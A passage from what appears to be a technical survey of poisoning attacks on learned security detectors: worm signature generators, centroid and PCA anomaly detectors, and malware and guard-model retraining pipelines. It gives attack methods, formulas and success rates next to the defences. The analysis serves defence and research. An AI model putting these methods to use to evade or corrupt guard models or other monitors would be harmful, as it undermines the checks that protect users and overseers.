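| 200 | 0% | 52% | 28% |
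| 500 | 0% | 15% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1% | 14% |

A low *p* makes the first signatures useless, but the learner soon drops each spurious feature once it finds a sample without it. A high *p* keeps the features in the signature for longer, but more of the new copies contain them all and get caught. For s samples, the attacker does best with p = e^(−1/s), which is 0.995 when s = 200. The formula then gives a maximum false negative rate of 1 − e^(−a/(e·s)). This rate depends only on the ratio of features to samples, so to keep evading 52% of the time, an attacker needs two spurious features for every sample the learner will collect.

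An attacker can add those features without making the worm longer. Newsome and colleagues used an exploit that already needed 800 bytes of padding to work, and turned the padding into 400 two-byte features. They tested each signature on 1,000 new copies of the worm, and the results agreed with the formula.

Clustering doesn't help. If the algorithm puts all the worm samples in one cluster, the signature is the same as before. If it splits them, each signature comes from fewer samples, which have more red herrings in common, so the signatures together miss even more copies.

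Hamsa, a signature generator from 2006, does much better than Polygraph's conjunction learner because it stops adding tokens once the signature causes few enough false positives. After 100 samples with p = 0.995, Hamsa missed 5% of new copies, while Polygraph's learner missed 70%. But an attacker who can also put decoys in Hamsa's pool can influence which spurious tokens it selects, and so knows which one to leave out next.

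### Dropping one feature after each update

In a more damaging version of the attack, every early copy of the worm contains all 400 spurious features, and the signature requires all of them. The worm then stops including one feature, and the signature misses every copy. Once the learner receives a copy without that feature, it issues a signature that no longer requires the feature, and the worm drops another. The false negative rate stays at 100% until the learner has collected 400 samples.

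Newsome and colleagues simulated this with a million vulnerable machines and a learner that monitored 1,000 internet addresses. The worm tried addresses at random. The learner recognised every copy that reached it and instantly sent an updated signature to all the filters.

While the signature is useless, about 0.1% of the remaining uninfected machines become infected for each sample the learner receives. After *s* samples, the infected share is therefore about 1 − 0.999^s.

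| Worm | Infected machines, out of a million |
|---|---|
| Polymorphic only, stopped after 5 samples | 4,990 |
| Random red herrings, p = 0.999 | 305,000 |
| One red herring dropped per update | 330,000 |

Newsome and colleagues assumed that the learner would have a correct signature after five samples of a worm with no red herrings, so that worm stops there. If the worm drops one feature per update, the learner doesn't have a correct signature until 400 samples, and 1 − 0.999^400 is 33%.

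The simulation favours the defender because it ignores the time real updates take. With any delay, the worm can spread freely for at least 400 times as long as it takes to produce and distribute one signature. The attacker has to find out when each update has taken effect, but loses little by waiting too long. The random version does not need this information and infected almost as many machines.

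The calculation also assumes that each update uses all the samples collected so far. If the learner trained only on the latest batch, the worm could bring back features it had dropped earlier, and the learner might never reach a correct signature. A defender who deletes old flagged inputs to save space may therefore lose the main protection against this attack.

### Setting the threshold on normal traffic

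Red herrings have little effect on Polygraph's Bayes signatures because of how Polygraph sets the threshold. Suppose the worm's necessary tokens have a total score of 6 and four red herrings add 1 point each, so that every known worm sample scores 10. A different learner might set the threshold just low enough to catch all of these samples, which would be 10. A copy with one fewer red herring would then score 9 and get through.

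Polygraph instead uses the innocuous pool to set the threshold at a level that keeps false positives below a fixed limit. The red herrings don't occur in normal traffic, so they don't change the threshold. If it is 5, the worm can drop all four red herrings and still exceed it with a score of 6.

This protection fails if the extra features occur in normal traffic. In what Newsome and colleagues call a correlated-outlier attack, the attacker chooses features that tend to appear together in a small share of harmless flows, such as one uncommon type of request. Each copy of the worm includes only some of these features, but the learner associates all of them with the worm. A harmless flow that contains the full set can therefore score higher than the worm.

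For example, suppose the attacker uses ten features, each found in 5% of harmless flows, and puts a random three of them in every worm copy. Each feature then appears in 30% of worm samples, which makes it six times as common there as in harmless traffic. Suppose also that the worm's necessary tokens appear together in 0.008% of harmless flows, roughly the rate for the two exploit bytes in the Apache worm. Without the logarithm, token scores multiply instead of adding:

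- A harmless flow with all ten features scores 6^10, or about 60 million.
- A worm copy with three of them scores 6^3 × (1 / 0.00008), or 2.7 million.

A threshold low enough to catch the worm would also block every harmless flow with the ten features. A higher threshold would let both through. More worm samples don't help, because all the learner's estimates are already correct. The error comes from adding up the features as though they were independent when they actually occur together.

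The attacker can't see the innocuous pool and has to guess how common the features are in it. Newsome and colleagues calculated that the attack works over a wide range of frequencies, so the guess can be quite inaccurate. Their evidence for this is mainly mathematical, but a closely related method, using "Firefox/0.10.1" decoys, worked on real web traffic. Newsome and colleagues also point out that the attack applies to Bayesian spam filters.

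Poisoning either pool makes the attack easier. Decoys that contain all ten features raise those features' scores and lower the scores of the worm's necessary tokens. The worm may then not need to carry any of the ten. An attacker can also send harmless flows with invented features, hoping the flows enter the innocuous pool. If they do, the attacker knows roughly how common those features are in that pool.

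Polygraph warns that an attacker could poison the innocuous pool by planting flows that contain the worm's necessary tokens, so that a good signature would appear to cause false positives. It suggests using traffic from about a month earlier, before the attacker knew which tokens the worm would need. But invented features don't depend on the worm, so a patient attacker can plant them before finding a flaw to exploit.

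### Getting the filter to block harmless traffic

In the correlated-outlier attack, blocking harmless traffic is one of two outcomes that suit the attacker. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) studies attackers for whom this is the only goal. In an allergy attack, the attacker manipulates the signature generator into writing signatures that match legitimate traffic, so the filter cuts users off from the system it was supposed to protect.

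If a generator flags everything sent by a machine that has scanned for servers, an attacker can corrupt the pool without a worm or a flaw in the server. The attacker could scan some unused addresses and then request a website's home page several times. These requests would enter the flagged pool, the learner would extract the strings they have in common, and the resulting signature would block everyone who requested the home page.

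*Paper 4* (2007), a blogger's summary of the work, attributes the weakness to using different methods to detect an attack and to write its signature. In the home-page example, the generator flags a flow because of how the sender behaved but writes the signature from the flow's content. An attacker can behave suspiciously while sending any content.

One defence is to test each new signature on a corpus, a stored collection of normal traffic, and reject signatures that match too much of it. Polygraph does this with its innocuous pool, and the test would probably stop the attack on the home page. A follow-up paper, *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (Chung and Mok, 2007), argues that a corpus is not enough.

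One reason is that normal traffic changes. A corpus from last month contains no requests for a page published this morning, so a signature that blocks the new page appears to cause no false positives. A more recent corpus would reduce this problem, but it would also make it easier for attackers to plant their own flows in it just before an attack.

Another reason is that small errors add up. Suppose the defender accepts any signature that matches less than 1% of the corpus. An attacker who induces 40 signatures, each matching a different 0.5% of traffic, could block 20% of it without breaking the rule. A limit on the total for all signatures would prevent this, but the attacker could then use up the limit with false signatures, leaving no room for one against a real worm. The defender would also need a way to remove signatures that had matched only harmless traffic.

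A sound first classifier would keep the home-page requests out of the flagged pool, because they don't exploit anything. But it would still admit a real worm that carried strings from a chosen type of harmless request. Newsome and colleagues note that attackers can aim a correlated-outlier attack at one kind of traffic in this way.

### How many mistakes an attacker can force

Each of these attacks targets a particular method of writing signatures, but Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved in *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries* that an attacker can force any algorithm of this general type to make at least a certain number of mistakes.

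In their model, the correct signature is a conjunction of *n* critical tokens. For each critical token, the attacker creates a reflecting set of *r* tokens, containing the real one and r − 1 others that look equally likely to the learner, so there are r^n possible signatures. The learner classifies one flow at a time, and after each one it finds out the correct answer and can update itself.

An attacker can force any deterministic algorithm to make at least n log₂ r mistakes. The attacker sends a flow that contains half of one reflecting set and all the tokens in the others, so the flow is malicious only if the real token is in that half. Whichever answer the learner gives, it is wrong for some possible signatures, and the mistake rules out only half of the set. The attacker can repeat this log₂ r times for each critical token.

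The bounds are much higher for a learner allowed only one kind of error. The table shows the minimum for reflecting sets of 256 tokens and a worm with two critical tokens, such as the Lion worm.

| Learner | Minimum number of mistakes | With n = 2 and r = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Any deterministic algorithm | n log₂ r | 16 |
| Any randomised algorithm, on average | ½ n log₂ r | 8 |
| No false positives allowed | n(r − 1) missed attacks | 510 |
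| No false negatives allowed | r^n − 1 harmless flows blocked | 65,535 |

A learner that must never block a harmless flow has to require every token that might be critical, and it can rule out spurious tokens only when it misses an attack. The worm that drops one spurious token per update exploits this, forcing a round of misses for each one. A learner that must never miss an attack has to learn from harmless flows, which reveal less because each shows only that at least one critical token is missing, while a malicious flow is certain to contain them all.

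This is an argument against defenders insisting on zero errors of either kind. Winnow, an existing algorithm that adjusts token weights after each mistake, makes at most about n(log r + log n) mistakes. That is close to the general minimum, but Winnow achieves it by making both kinds of error.

Most of the proof's assumptions favour the defender. Every label is correct, the learner can update after each mistake, and the true signature never changes. If one of these fails, the learner may never reach the right answer. The proof also assumes that the attacker knows which features the learner uses and can find convincing substitutes for the critical tokens. An attacker without such substitutes could not force these mistakes, but Venkataraman and colleagues argue that substitutes existed for the signature generators of the time.

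The bounds are also lower when attacks differ clearly from normal traffic. Venkataraman and colleagues measure this with the overlap ratio *d*, the largest share of the critical tokens that appear together in normal traffic. If the learner only has to classify attacks and regularly occurring traffic correctly, the minimum number of mistakes for algorithms that add up weighted features falls to log r / log(1/d). If a signature has ten tokens, at most five of which appear together in normal traffic, and the reflecting sets have size r = 256, the minimum is 8 mistakes instead of 80.

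These results apply to learners that search for patterns in features the attacker can manipulate. They do not give a number for neural networks such as image classifiers or guard models, whose errors can't be fully described by a list of missing tokens.

Newsome and colleagues recommend giving the learner better evidence than the bytes alone. By monitoring the vulnerable server while a worm takes it over, a defender can identify which parts of the flow made the exploit work and ignore the rest. Red herrings would then be much less likely to enter the signature, because the exploit works without them. This requires running the vulnerable software, which is harder than recording traffic at a network gateway. A comparable test for a guard model would delete parts of a flagged jailbreak and check whether the language model still gives a harmful answer.

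## How slow poisoning moves the boundary between normal and suspicious

Decoys and red herrings corrupt what a system learns from flagged inputs. Many detectors also learn from the inputs they let through, to keep up with changes in ordinary traffic. An attacker can exploit this by sending inputs that are slightly unusual, but not unusual enough to be flagged. The detector adds each one to its data on normal traffic, which moves the boundary a little towards a planned attack. Once the attack falls inside the boundary, the detector doesn't flag it, so the system can't learn from it by retraining on flagged inputs.

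### A detector that follows the average

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how many such inputs an attacker needs. Their detector treats each input as a point, meaning a list of numbers. For a web request, the numbers can record how often each sequence of three bytes occurs. The detector stores the mean c of n past inputs, called the centroid, and flags a new input x if it is farther from the mean than a fixed radius r:

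flag x if ‖x − c‖ > r

The detector updates its mean using only the inputs it accepts, so the accepted region is a sphere of constant size whose centre shifts with the accepted traffic. Kloft and Laskov keep the radius r fixed partly because attackers could poison a radius learned from data.

The attacker has an exploit that lies outside the sphere and wants the detector to accept it. The attacker can send new inputs but can't change old ones, and always knows where the mean is. Knowing the mean is a fairly realistic assumption, since anyone who can watch traffic to the same service can estimate it.

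In the simplest update, each accepted input moves the mean 1/n of the way towards itself:

c_new = c + (x − c)/n

An input farther from the mean moves the mean more, but an input more than r away gets flagged and has no effect. The best poisoned input therefore lies on the edge of the sphere, on the line from the mean to the exploit. It moves the mean by r/n. The sphere moves with the mean, so the attacker can place the next input r/n farther along the line.

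### Fixed window or unlimited memory

If n stays fixed, every poisoned input moves the mean by the same amount. After i of them, the displacement D, measured in radii, is

D = i/n

If the detector never forgets anything, each new input has less weight than the one before. The displacement is then at most a sum of shrinking steps:

D ≤ 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Solving for i gives a minimum of n(e^D − 1) poisoned inputs, so the number needed grows exponentially with the distance. Kloft and Laskov credit this result to Nelson and Joseph (2006), and it also appears in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006). With n = 500, moving the mean by three radii takes 1,500 poisoned inputs with a fixed window and about 9,500 with unlimited memory.

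The i/n formula is exact when each new input replaces a copy of the current mean, and correct on average when it replaces a random stored input. Kloft and Laskov treat a window that drops its oldest input as a similar case, but the attack is faster there because the first inputs to drop out are clean ones that kept the sphere near the original mean. The displacement grows as e^(i/n) − 1 until the window contains only poison, and its growth eventually settles at about two radii for every n poisoned inputs.

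The table compares the three cases for n = 500, with larger numbers rounded.

| Displacement needed | Fixed window, mean replaced | Fixed window, oldest dropped | Unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 90 | 83 | 99 |
| 1 radius | 500 | 350 | 860 |
| 3 radii | 1,500 | 840 | 9,540 |
| 5 radii | 2,500 | 1,340 | 73,700 |

Unlimited memory is a strong defence against exploits that look very different from normal traffic, but it makes almost no difference against those just outside the boundary. All the exploits in Kloft and Laskov's tests were just outside it.

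Another option is to drop the stored input most similar to the new one, which keeps the window varied. In simulations with 100 stored points, the displacement still grew in proportion to the number of poisoned inputs, although Kloft and Laskov had expected this rule to make poisoning harder. The displacement grew faster when each point had more dimensions, and with many dimensions the rule was even less secure than replacing the mean.

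### The cost of a long memory

Unlimited memory also slows the detector's response to legitimate change. Suppose a website's redesign changes its visitors' requests after the detector has averaged a million of the old kind. Even if the detector accepts every new request, it needs another million to move the mean halfway to their centre and nine million to move it 90% of the way. A detector that averages only the latest 500 requests catches up completely after 500 new ones. Until the mean catches up, a detector may flag harmless requests and miss attacks that resemble the old requests.

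If the redesign moves all the requests outside the sphere, neither detector adapts, because each flags every new request and learns from none of them. The defender then has to reset the mean by hand. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large fixed window as a compromise, since doubling the window size n doubles the number of poisoned inputs the attacker needs. Doubling n also roughly doubles the time the detector takes to adapt to a legitimate change.

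Retraining in batches limits the speed of the attack in another way. Barreno and colleagues point out that sending every poisoned input before the first retraining has a limited effect. All of the inputs have to lie inside the current sphere, so one retraining can't move the mean by more than one radius, however many there are. A detector retrained weekly would take at least three weeks to move three radii, but an exploit 0.18 radii outside the boundary could get through after a single retraining.

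### When honest traffic pulls the mean back

So far the attacker has supplied every input. In practice, honest inputs keep arriving and pull the mean back towards its original position. Suppose the attacker supplies a share v of the inputs and the detector accepts every honest one. When the mean has moved by D radii, a poisoned input pushes it forward by 1/n of a radius, and an honest input pulls it back by D/n on average. The expected movement per input is

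v/n − (1 − v)D/n

This becomes zero when D = v/(1 − v). The mean settles about 0.053 radii from its starting point at a share of 5%, and 0.25 radii away at 20%. Sending poison for longer doesn't move it further on average, so an attacker with a small share of the traffic can't reach a distant exploit. With unlimited memory alone, that attack is still possible but takes a lot of poison.

The window size n affects how quickly the attacker approaches this limit, but not the limit itself. With n = 1,000 and a share of 5%, the mean moves 90% of the way there after about 2,400 inputs, of which about 120 are poisoned. A small window also lets the mean fluctuate more, so an attack that falls short on average may still succeed by chance.

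How far slow poisoning moves the boundary depends on the attacker's share of the inputs used for updating, which can be much higher than their share of a day's traffic. If honest traffic drops at night, the same number of poisoned requests makes up more of the inputs in an update window. A defender can limit how many training inputs come from each sender or each hour, though an attacker with many addresses can get around a limit per sender.

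The calculation also assumes that honest traffic stays centred on the same point, but a detector that keeps updating does so to follow changes in that traffic. If honest inputs drift towards the exploit, the attacker has less distance to cover, and the limit no longer guarantees safety.

### Stopping updates when false alarms rise

As the sphere moves, some honest inputs on the far side fall outside it. The detector flags them, so they no longer pull the mean back, and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that resets the detector to a safe earlier state if its false positive rate exceeds a limit α. With this rule, the expected displacement is at most

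(v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α))

If α is zero, this reduces to v/(1 − v). The next table gives the maximum expected displacement in radii.

| Attacker's share of inputs | All honest inputs accepted | False positive limit 0.5% | False positive limit 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.108 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.117 | 0.170 |
| 15% | 0.176 | 0.182 | 0.238 |
| 20% | 0.250 | 0.256 | 0.316 |

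A strict limit keeps the result close to the simpler formula, while a 5% limit roughly doubles the displacement an attacker with 5% of the inputs can cause. The proof also assumes that honest traffic is spread symmetrically around its mean in the direction of the attack.

In practice, the defender can stop updating the detector when false alarms pass the limit, instead of resetting it. This requires knowing which alarms are false. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new training data, for example for 24 hours, and updating the detector only once there is enough data to estimate the false positive rate. Trusted held-out inputs would give a more accurate estimate if they still resemble current traffic.

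If the limit on the false positive rate is too low, normal variation keeps updates switched off almost permanently. An attacker may also want to stop updates, and could do so by sending harmless but unusual requests that raise the measured false positive rate. The detector would then fall behind legitimate changes in requests.

### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their formulas on web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute. They sampled 2,950 of about 145,000 requests and added 69 attacks based on 20 real exploits.

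In the first test, the attacker controlled all new traffic. The detector started with 250 requests and dropped the stored request most similar to each new one. Every exploit eventually got through, after between about 5 and 88 poisoned requests (2% to 35% of the number of training requests). The mean moved roughly half as fast as i/n predicts, partly because a real request can only approximate the ideal poisoned point. The attacker can build a poisoned request by joining pieces of ordinary requests and putting them in a part of the message that the web server ignores.

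The next test measured what share of the traffic the attacker would need. With 1,000 training requests and a radius that gave a 0.1% false positive rate, the exploits lay 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the sphere. Setting v/(1 − v) equal to these distances, where v is the attacker's share, gives 5.5% to 15.2%.

Kloft and Laskov then simulated attacks with the nearest and the farthest exploit, using the update that replaces the mean.

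| Exploit | Predicted share needed | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin (nearest) | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV (farthest) | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The predictions fit both exploits well. On a busy website, 5% of the traffic may be too expensive for an attacker to produce, but on a small one it could be a few hundred requests a day.

The evidence for the stopping rule is weaker. After measuring false positives during simulated attacks, Kloft and Laskov judged that a 0.5% limit would not disrupt normal operation. The simulations tested whether the predicted shares are right, but not whether the rule stops an attack that would otherwise succeed. An exploit close to the boundary requires only a small shift, which may cause too few false alarms to trigger the rule.

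*Adversarial Anomaly Detection* applies a similar approach to three other types of detector, including one that flags points in sparsely populated regions. It estimates the minimum number of poisoned samples an attacker would need and compares the estimates with the numbers needed on standard test data.

### Poisoning a network detector over several weeks

The centroid detector learns only where normal traffic is centred. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) attacked a detector that also learns how normal traffic varies. The detector monitored Abilene, a US research network with 12 main sites, by measuring the traffic on each link every five minutes.

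The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. On Abilene, four directions accounted for most of the normal variation, such as many links becoming busy at the same time of day. The detector subtracts the part of each measurement that lies along these directions and raises an alarm if the remainder is too large. Each week it retrains on the previous week's measurements, excluding any it flagged.

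An attacker who wants to flood one route through the network without raising an alarm first adds irregular amounts of extra traffic, called chaff, to that route. The chaff makes traffic on the route vary more, so the retrained detector treats large swings there as normal. In the most practical version, the attacker watches one link and adds chaff when the link is already busier than usual.

Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods. After one week of chaff that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%. An attacker who could see every link and knew future traffic levels raised the miss rate to 38% with the same amount of chaff, but few real attackers could obtain that information. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) found that only 4% extra traffic doubled the miss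 rate, which started at about 4%.

A sudden increase in traffic might attract attention, so Rubinstein and colleagues also tested a slower attack called Boiling Frog. The attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more each week. The detector discards some of the chaff before retraining, but training on the rest makes it more tolerant of the next week's chaff. When traffic on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%.

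Filtering the training data with the current detector did little to stop the poisoning. In the slower versions of the attack, including the one with 5% growth, the detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff each week. With 15% growth, it rejected more at first, but its rejection rate also fell to about 5% after about a month.

To reach the same 50% in a single week, the attacker had to raise traffic by about 18%. If growth of 5% a week compounds, traffic after three weeks is about 16% above its original level, which is nearly as large an increase. The main advantage of the slow attack is that each week looks much like the one before. A defender who compares each new model only with its predecessor could therefore miss the attack, but comparing it with the original model would show the accumulated change.

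The Boiling Frog results come from simulated traffic whose overall pattern stayed the same from week to week. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of real data, but the traffic changed so much that the PCA detector worked inconsistently even without poisoning. They argue that failing under easy, stable conditions is strong evidence against the detector. The results are weaker evidence of how quickly the attack would work on a real network, where legitimate changes in traffic could hide the chaff or counteract it.

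### The ANTIDOTE defence

PCA is easy to poison because it measures variation by squaring distances from the mean, which gives a few extreme measurements great influence. ANTIDOTE instead looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation, or MAD:

MAD = median of |xᵢ − median(x)|

The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a standard deviation of about 1.6 and a median absolute deviation (MAD) of 1. If the 5 becomes 500, the standard deviation rises to about 222, while the MAD is still 1. An attacker has to control half the data to make the MAD arbitrarily large.

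ANTIDOTE also centres the data with a type of median and sets its alarm threshold from the median and median absolute deviation (MAD) of the residuals. For the threshold, it assumes a distribution in which large residuals are more common than in a normal distribution, because that fitted the network data better.

Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, compared how well PCA and ANTIDOTE separated floods from ordinary traffic at every possible threshold. The two detectors performed about equally well on unpoisoned data. Adding 10% chaff made PCA much worse but ANTIDOTE only slightly worse. With 20% chaff, PCA did little better than random guessing. ANTIDOTE also protected two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles on which PCA was likely to miss floods even without poisoning.

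Medians might not help as much against the centroid attack, where poisoned inputs are never extreme. How much they help depends on how closely honest traffic clusters around its centre. If honest inputs are spread evenly across the sphere along the line of the attack, a 5% share of poison moves the median by 0.053 radii, exactly as far as the mean. If they form a bell curve with a standard deviation of a third of the radius, the median moves by only about 0.022 radii.

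### What changes with neural networks

The centroid results still apply to one common use of neural networks. A defender can use a trained network to turn each input into a list of numbers, leave the network unchanged, and update only the mean of those lists. This is a centroid detector that uses the lists in place of the original measurements. Kloft and Laskov show that their formulas remain valid under a fixed transformation, as long as the transformed honest traffic meets the same conditions. The formulas may overestimate what the attacker can do, because the attacker has to find a real input that the network converts to the ideal poisoned point.

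If the defender retrains the network itself, several of the assumptions fail. In a centroid detector that uses the simplest update, no accepted input can move the mean by more than r/n. A neural network has no such limit, because the effect of an example depends on the size of the model's error, the learning rate and how often training repeats the example. Training also changes how the network represents every other input, so the same radius can cover different inputs after retraining.

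The attacker's share of the data also becomes a less reliable guide. The limit v/(1 − v) shrinks as honest traffic grows, but in the language models that Souly and colleagues poisoned, the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share. Their experiments show that adding honest data doesn't always weaken an attack, though they did not involve detectors that update continuously.

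This may be because honest inputs don't always counteract the poisoning of a neural network. Every honest input affects the centroid, wherever the exploit lies, but inputs without the trigger do little to weaken a backdoor. Min and colleagues needed only a few poisoned images to restore backdoors that earlier repairs had suppressed.

The stopping rule has the same weakness. A sphere that moves towards an exploit has to exclude some honest inputs, which raises the false positive rate if the shift is large enough. But a neural network can learn to accept inputs with a trigger while classifying all others as before. The false positive rate would then not increase, and the defender would have no reason to stop the updates.

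Limiting repeated changes in one direction might slow an attack like Boiling Frog. Kaneko and colleagues do something similar by weakening the part of each update that matches recent ones. But legitimate traffic can also change steadily in one direction, and the limit would make the detector slower to adapt.

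## Poisoning the retraining of malware detectors and guard models

Researchers can calculate how poisoning affects a worm filter or a centroid detector, but malware detectors and guard models are too complex for that, so the evidence comes from experiments. Malware detectors and guard models both retrain on material that strangers supply, often too much for people to check by hand. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) cites an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day. At that scale, software has to supply most of the labels, and attackers can target that automated labelling.

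### Malware labelled as harmless

Dolejš and colleagues built a small pipeline using 12,500 Windows programs. A detector trains on some of them, takes in new files from an outside feed and retrains. The attacker adds pieces of harmless programs to malware without changing what the malware does, then sends it to the feed.

The researchers gave all of this malware the label "harmless" and retrained the detector. Recall is the share of malware that the detector catches.

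| Training data | Poison | Recall | False positive rate | AUROC | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.992 | 0.60 |
| With lightly altered malware | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.992 | 0.79 |
| With the most heavily altered malware | 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.992 | 0.70 |

When the same files had the correct label, performance stayed stable. The wrong labels therefore did the harm.

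The retrained detector probably got less bad at detecting malware than the fall in recall suggests. It also raised fewer false alarms, and its AUROC hardly changed, so it still ranked malware above harmless files almost as well as before. The main change was a higher threshold. The pipeline is designed to keep false positives low, and malware labelled "harmless" counts as a false positive whenever it gets a high score, which would push the threshold up. If that is the cause, a defender could recover much of the lost recall by setting the threshold on a clean validation set. However, AUROC covers all thresholds, so it could stay nearly the same despite some damage at the strict thresholds that malware detectors use.

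Dolejš and colleagues also tested a filter made of three models, which examine a file's byte frequencies, its text and libraries, and its structure. A file enters the training data only if all three agree on it. The filter removed 95.6% of the most heavily altered malware, and the structural model alone caught 94.2%. But without any filter, that malware lowered recall by only 1.6 percentage points. The lightly altered files did most of the damage. The researchers describe these files as easy for the structural model to detect, but the 95.6% figure does not cover them.

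The filter kept only 84.5% of clean files. A company that received 560,000 clean files a day would have to review or discard about 87,000 of them. These are files on which the models disagree, so they probably include many of the new kinds of program that the detector most needs to be trained on.

The experiment covered one round of retraining. It also took the wrong labels as given, so it doesn't show how an attacker would get them into the pipeline.

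### Changing the antivirus label

The labels in many malware datasets come from antivirus engines. A common source is VirusTotal, a service that runs more than 70 engines on any file a user submits. Dataset builders label the file according to how many engines flag it as malicious.

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit this with a method called Bi-Iocane. Antivirus engines rely heavily on short byte patterns, so changing a few bytes can reverse their verdict. A learned detector's features summarise much more of the file, so the same change barely affects them. The detector therefore trains on a file that is almost identical to the original but has the opposite label.

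The attacker wants the next detector to misclassify one particular program in its original form, either by passing malware as harmless or by blocking a competitor's harmless program. The attacker submits an altered copy and many slight variants, then waits for someone to collect them as training data. The attack requires no knowledge of the detector.

The researchers used 13 antivirus engines and labelled a file harmless only if all 13 agreed. They trained eight types of detector on the results and attacked 60 programs at once, half of them malware.

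| Poisoned files per target | Share of training data, one target | Share of training data, all 60 targets | Targets misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.40% | 70% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.87% | 83% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 92% |

The paper stresses that 0.06% poison per target is enough for 92% success, but the training data behind that figure contained 3.71% poison in total. Tests with a single target are better evidence that 0.06% is enough. At that share, all eight detectors misclassified the WannaCry malware, and all eight misclassified a harmless program from Kaspersky's antivirus software.

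A routine accuracy check would not reveal the attack. The detectors' average F1 score on clean files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points.

An attack's average success rate across targets is also of little use to an attacker who needs to know whether one particular piece of malware will get through. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that averages over randomly chosen targets hide how hard some are to poison.

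### Why the standard filters failed

Yang, Wang and colleagues tested six existing defences. Five removed the 5% of training files in each class that looked most suspicious. The sixth split the training data into five parts, trained a detector on each and combined their votes. With labels from all 13 engines, the attack still succeeded against 82% to 87% of targets on average, compared with 92% without a defence.

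The five filters look for files that stand out, for example because of unusual internal responses or an unusual training error. Bi-Iocane's files stay close to normal ones, so the filters have little to detect. The attack can also lose many of its files and still usually succeed. With no filter, 25 poisoned files per target were enough for 82% success, so a filter could remove 75 of the 100 and still do no better than the best defence did. Voting has a similar weakness, because splitting 100 variants at random would put about 20 in each of the five parts.

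The number of variants may also be the attack's weak point. The researchers suggest grouping near-identical files and limiting how many files from each group enter the training data, or how much weight those files get. They also recommend recording where each file came from, and running files in an isolated environment when the antivirus engines disagree or their verdicts suddenly change. They did not test any of these measures.

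### Results on VirusTotal

The 13 engines stood in for VirusTotal, which limits how many files researchers can submit. A small test on VirusTotal itself gave different results for the two directions of attack. Altering 30 harmless programs raised the average number of engines reporting them as malware from 0 to 25.9. Dataset builders commonly label a file malicious once about ten engines report it, so these files could enter training data as malware.

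For 30 altered malware files, the average number of engines flagging each file fell from 52.4 to 29.4, which is still far too many for a "harmless" label. An attacker can get harmless software labelled as malware on the real service, but the test doesn't show that malware can get a harmless label there.

*Trust Under Siege* (2025) describes an earlier attack on Android detectors, which also produced harmless apps that antivirus engines consistently labelled as malicious. Unlike Bi-Iocane, this attack relied on a part of the app that common learned detectors ignore, so a detector that examined that part might resist it.

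### Poison with correct labels

A defender could have people label the files instead. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested such a system in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. To find new kinds of software, a second model called a drift detector picks out the files that differ most from the training data. People examine up to 500 of these files, label them correctly and add them to the training data.

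In clean-label poisoning, the attacker submits harmless programs that contain a trigger. Reviewers correctly label them harmless, and the retrained classifier may learn to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software. The attacker then adds the trigger to malware. Better labelling can't prevent this attack, because the labels are already correct.

The study reports that the trigger got 87% to 100% of Windows malware past the classifier after only 100 poisoned files. However, the researchers had designed the trigger to fool an unpoisoned classifier, and it did so before any poisoning. The table compares the same triggers before and after poisoning. Each range covers three models that the attacker used to design the triggers.

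| Malware and size of the change | Passed as harmless, no poisoning | Passed as harmless, after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, smallest change | 78–79% | 74–86% |
| Windows, largest change | 96–100% | 91–100% |
| Android, 50 features changed | 71–72% | 87–88% |
| Android, 500 features changed | 95–99% | almost 100% |

Poisoning clearly raised the attack's success rate for the small Android change, by about 15 percentage points. For Windows malware, it added little and sometimes lowered the success rate. The high success rates after poisoning are therefore mostly evidence that the classifier was already easy to fool before poisoning.

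To succeed completely, the malware also has to stay out of the 500 files that go to human reviewers, and more poison could make this harder. The drift detectors in these tests used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each file into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. As more poisoned programs entered the training data, the autoencoder had to keep them distinct, and it moved files with the trigger away from the centre of the harmless class. In one Windows test, increasing the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 raised the average distance of triggered malware from that centre from 1.15 to 2.33.

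A defender can't rely on this effect, because it did not appear on the same data when the autoencoder compressed files into 128 numbers instead of eight. The tests also favoured the attacker by assuming that every file added in retraining was poisoned.

### Telling poison from legitimate change

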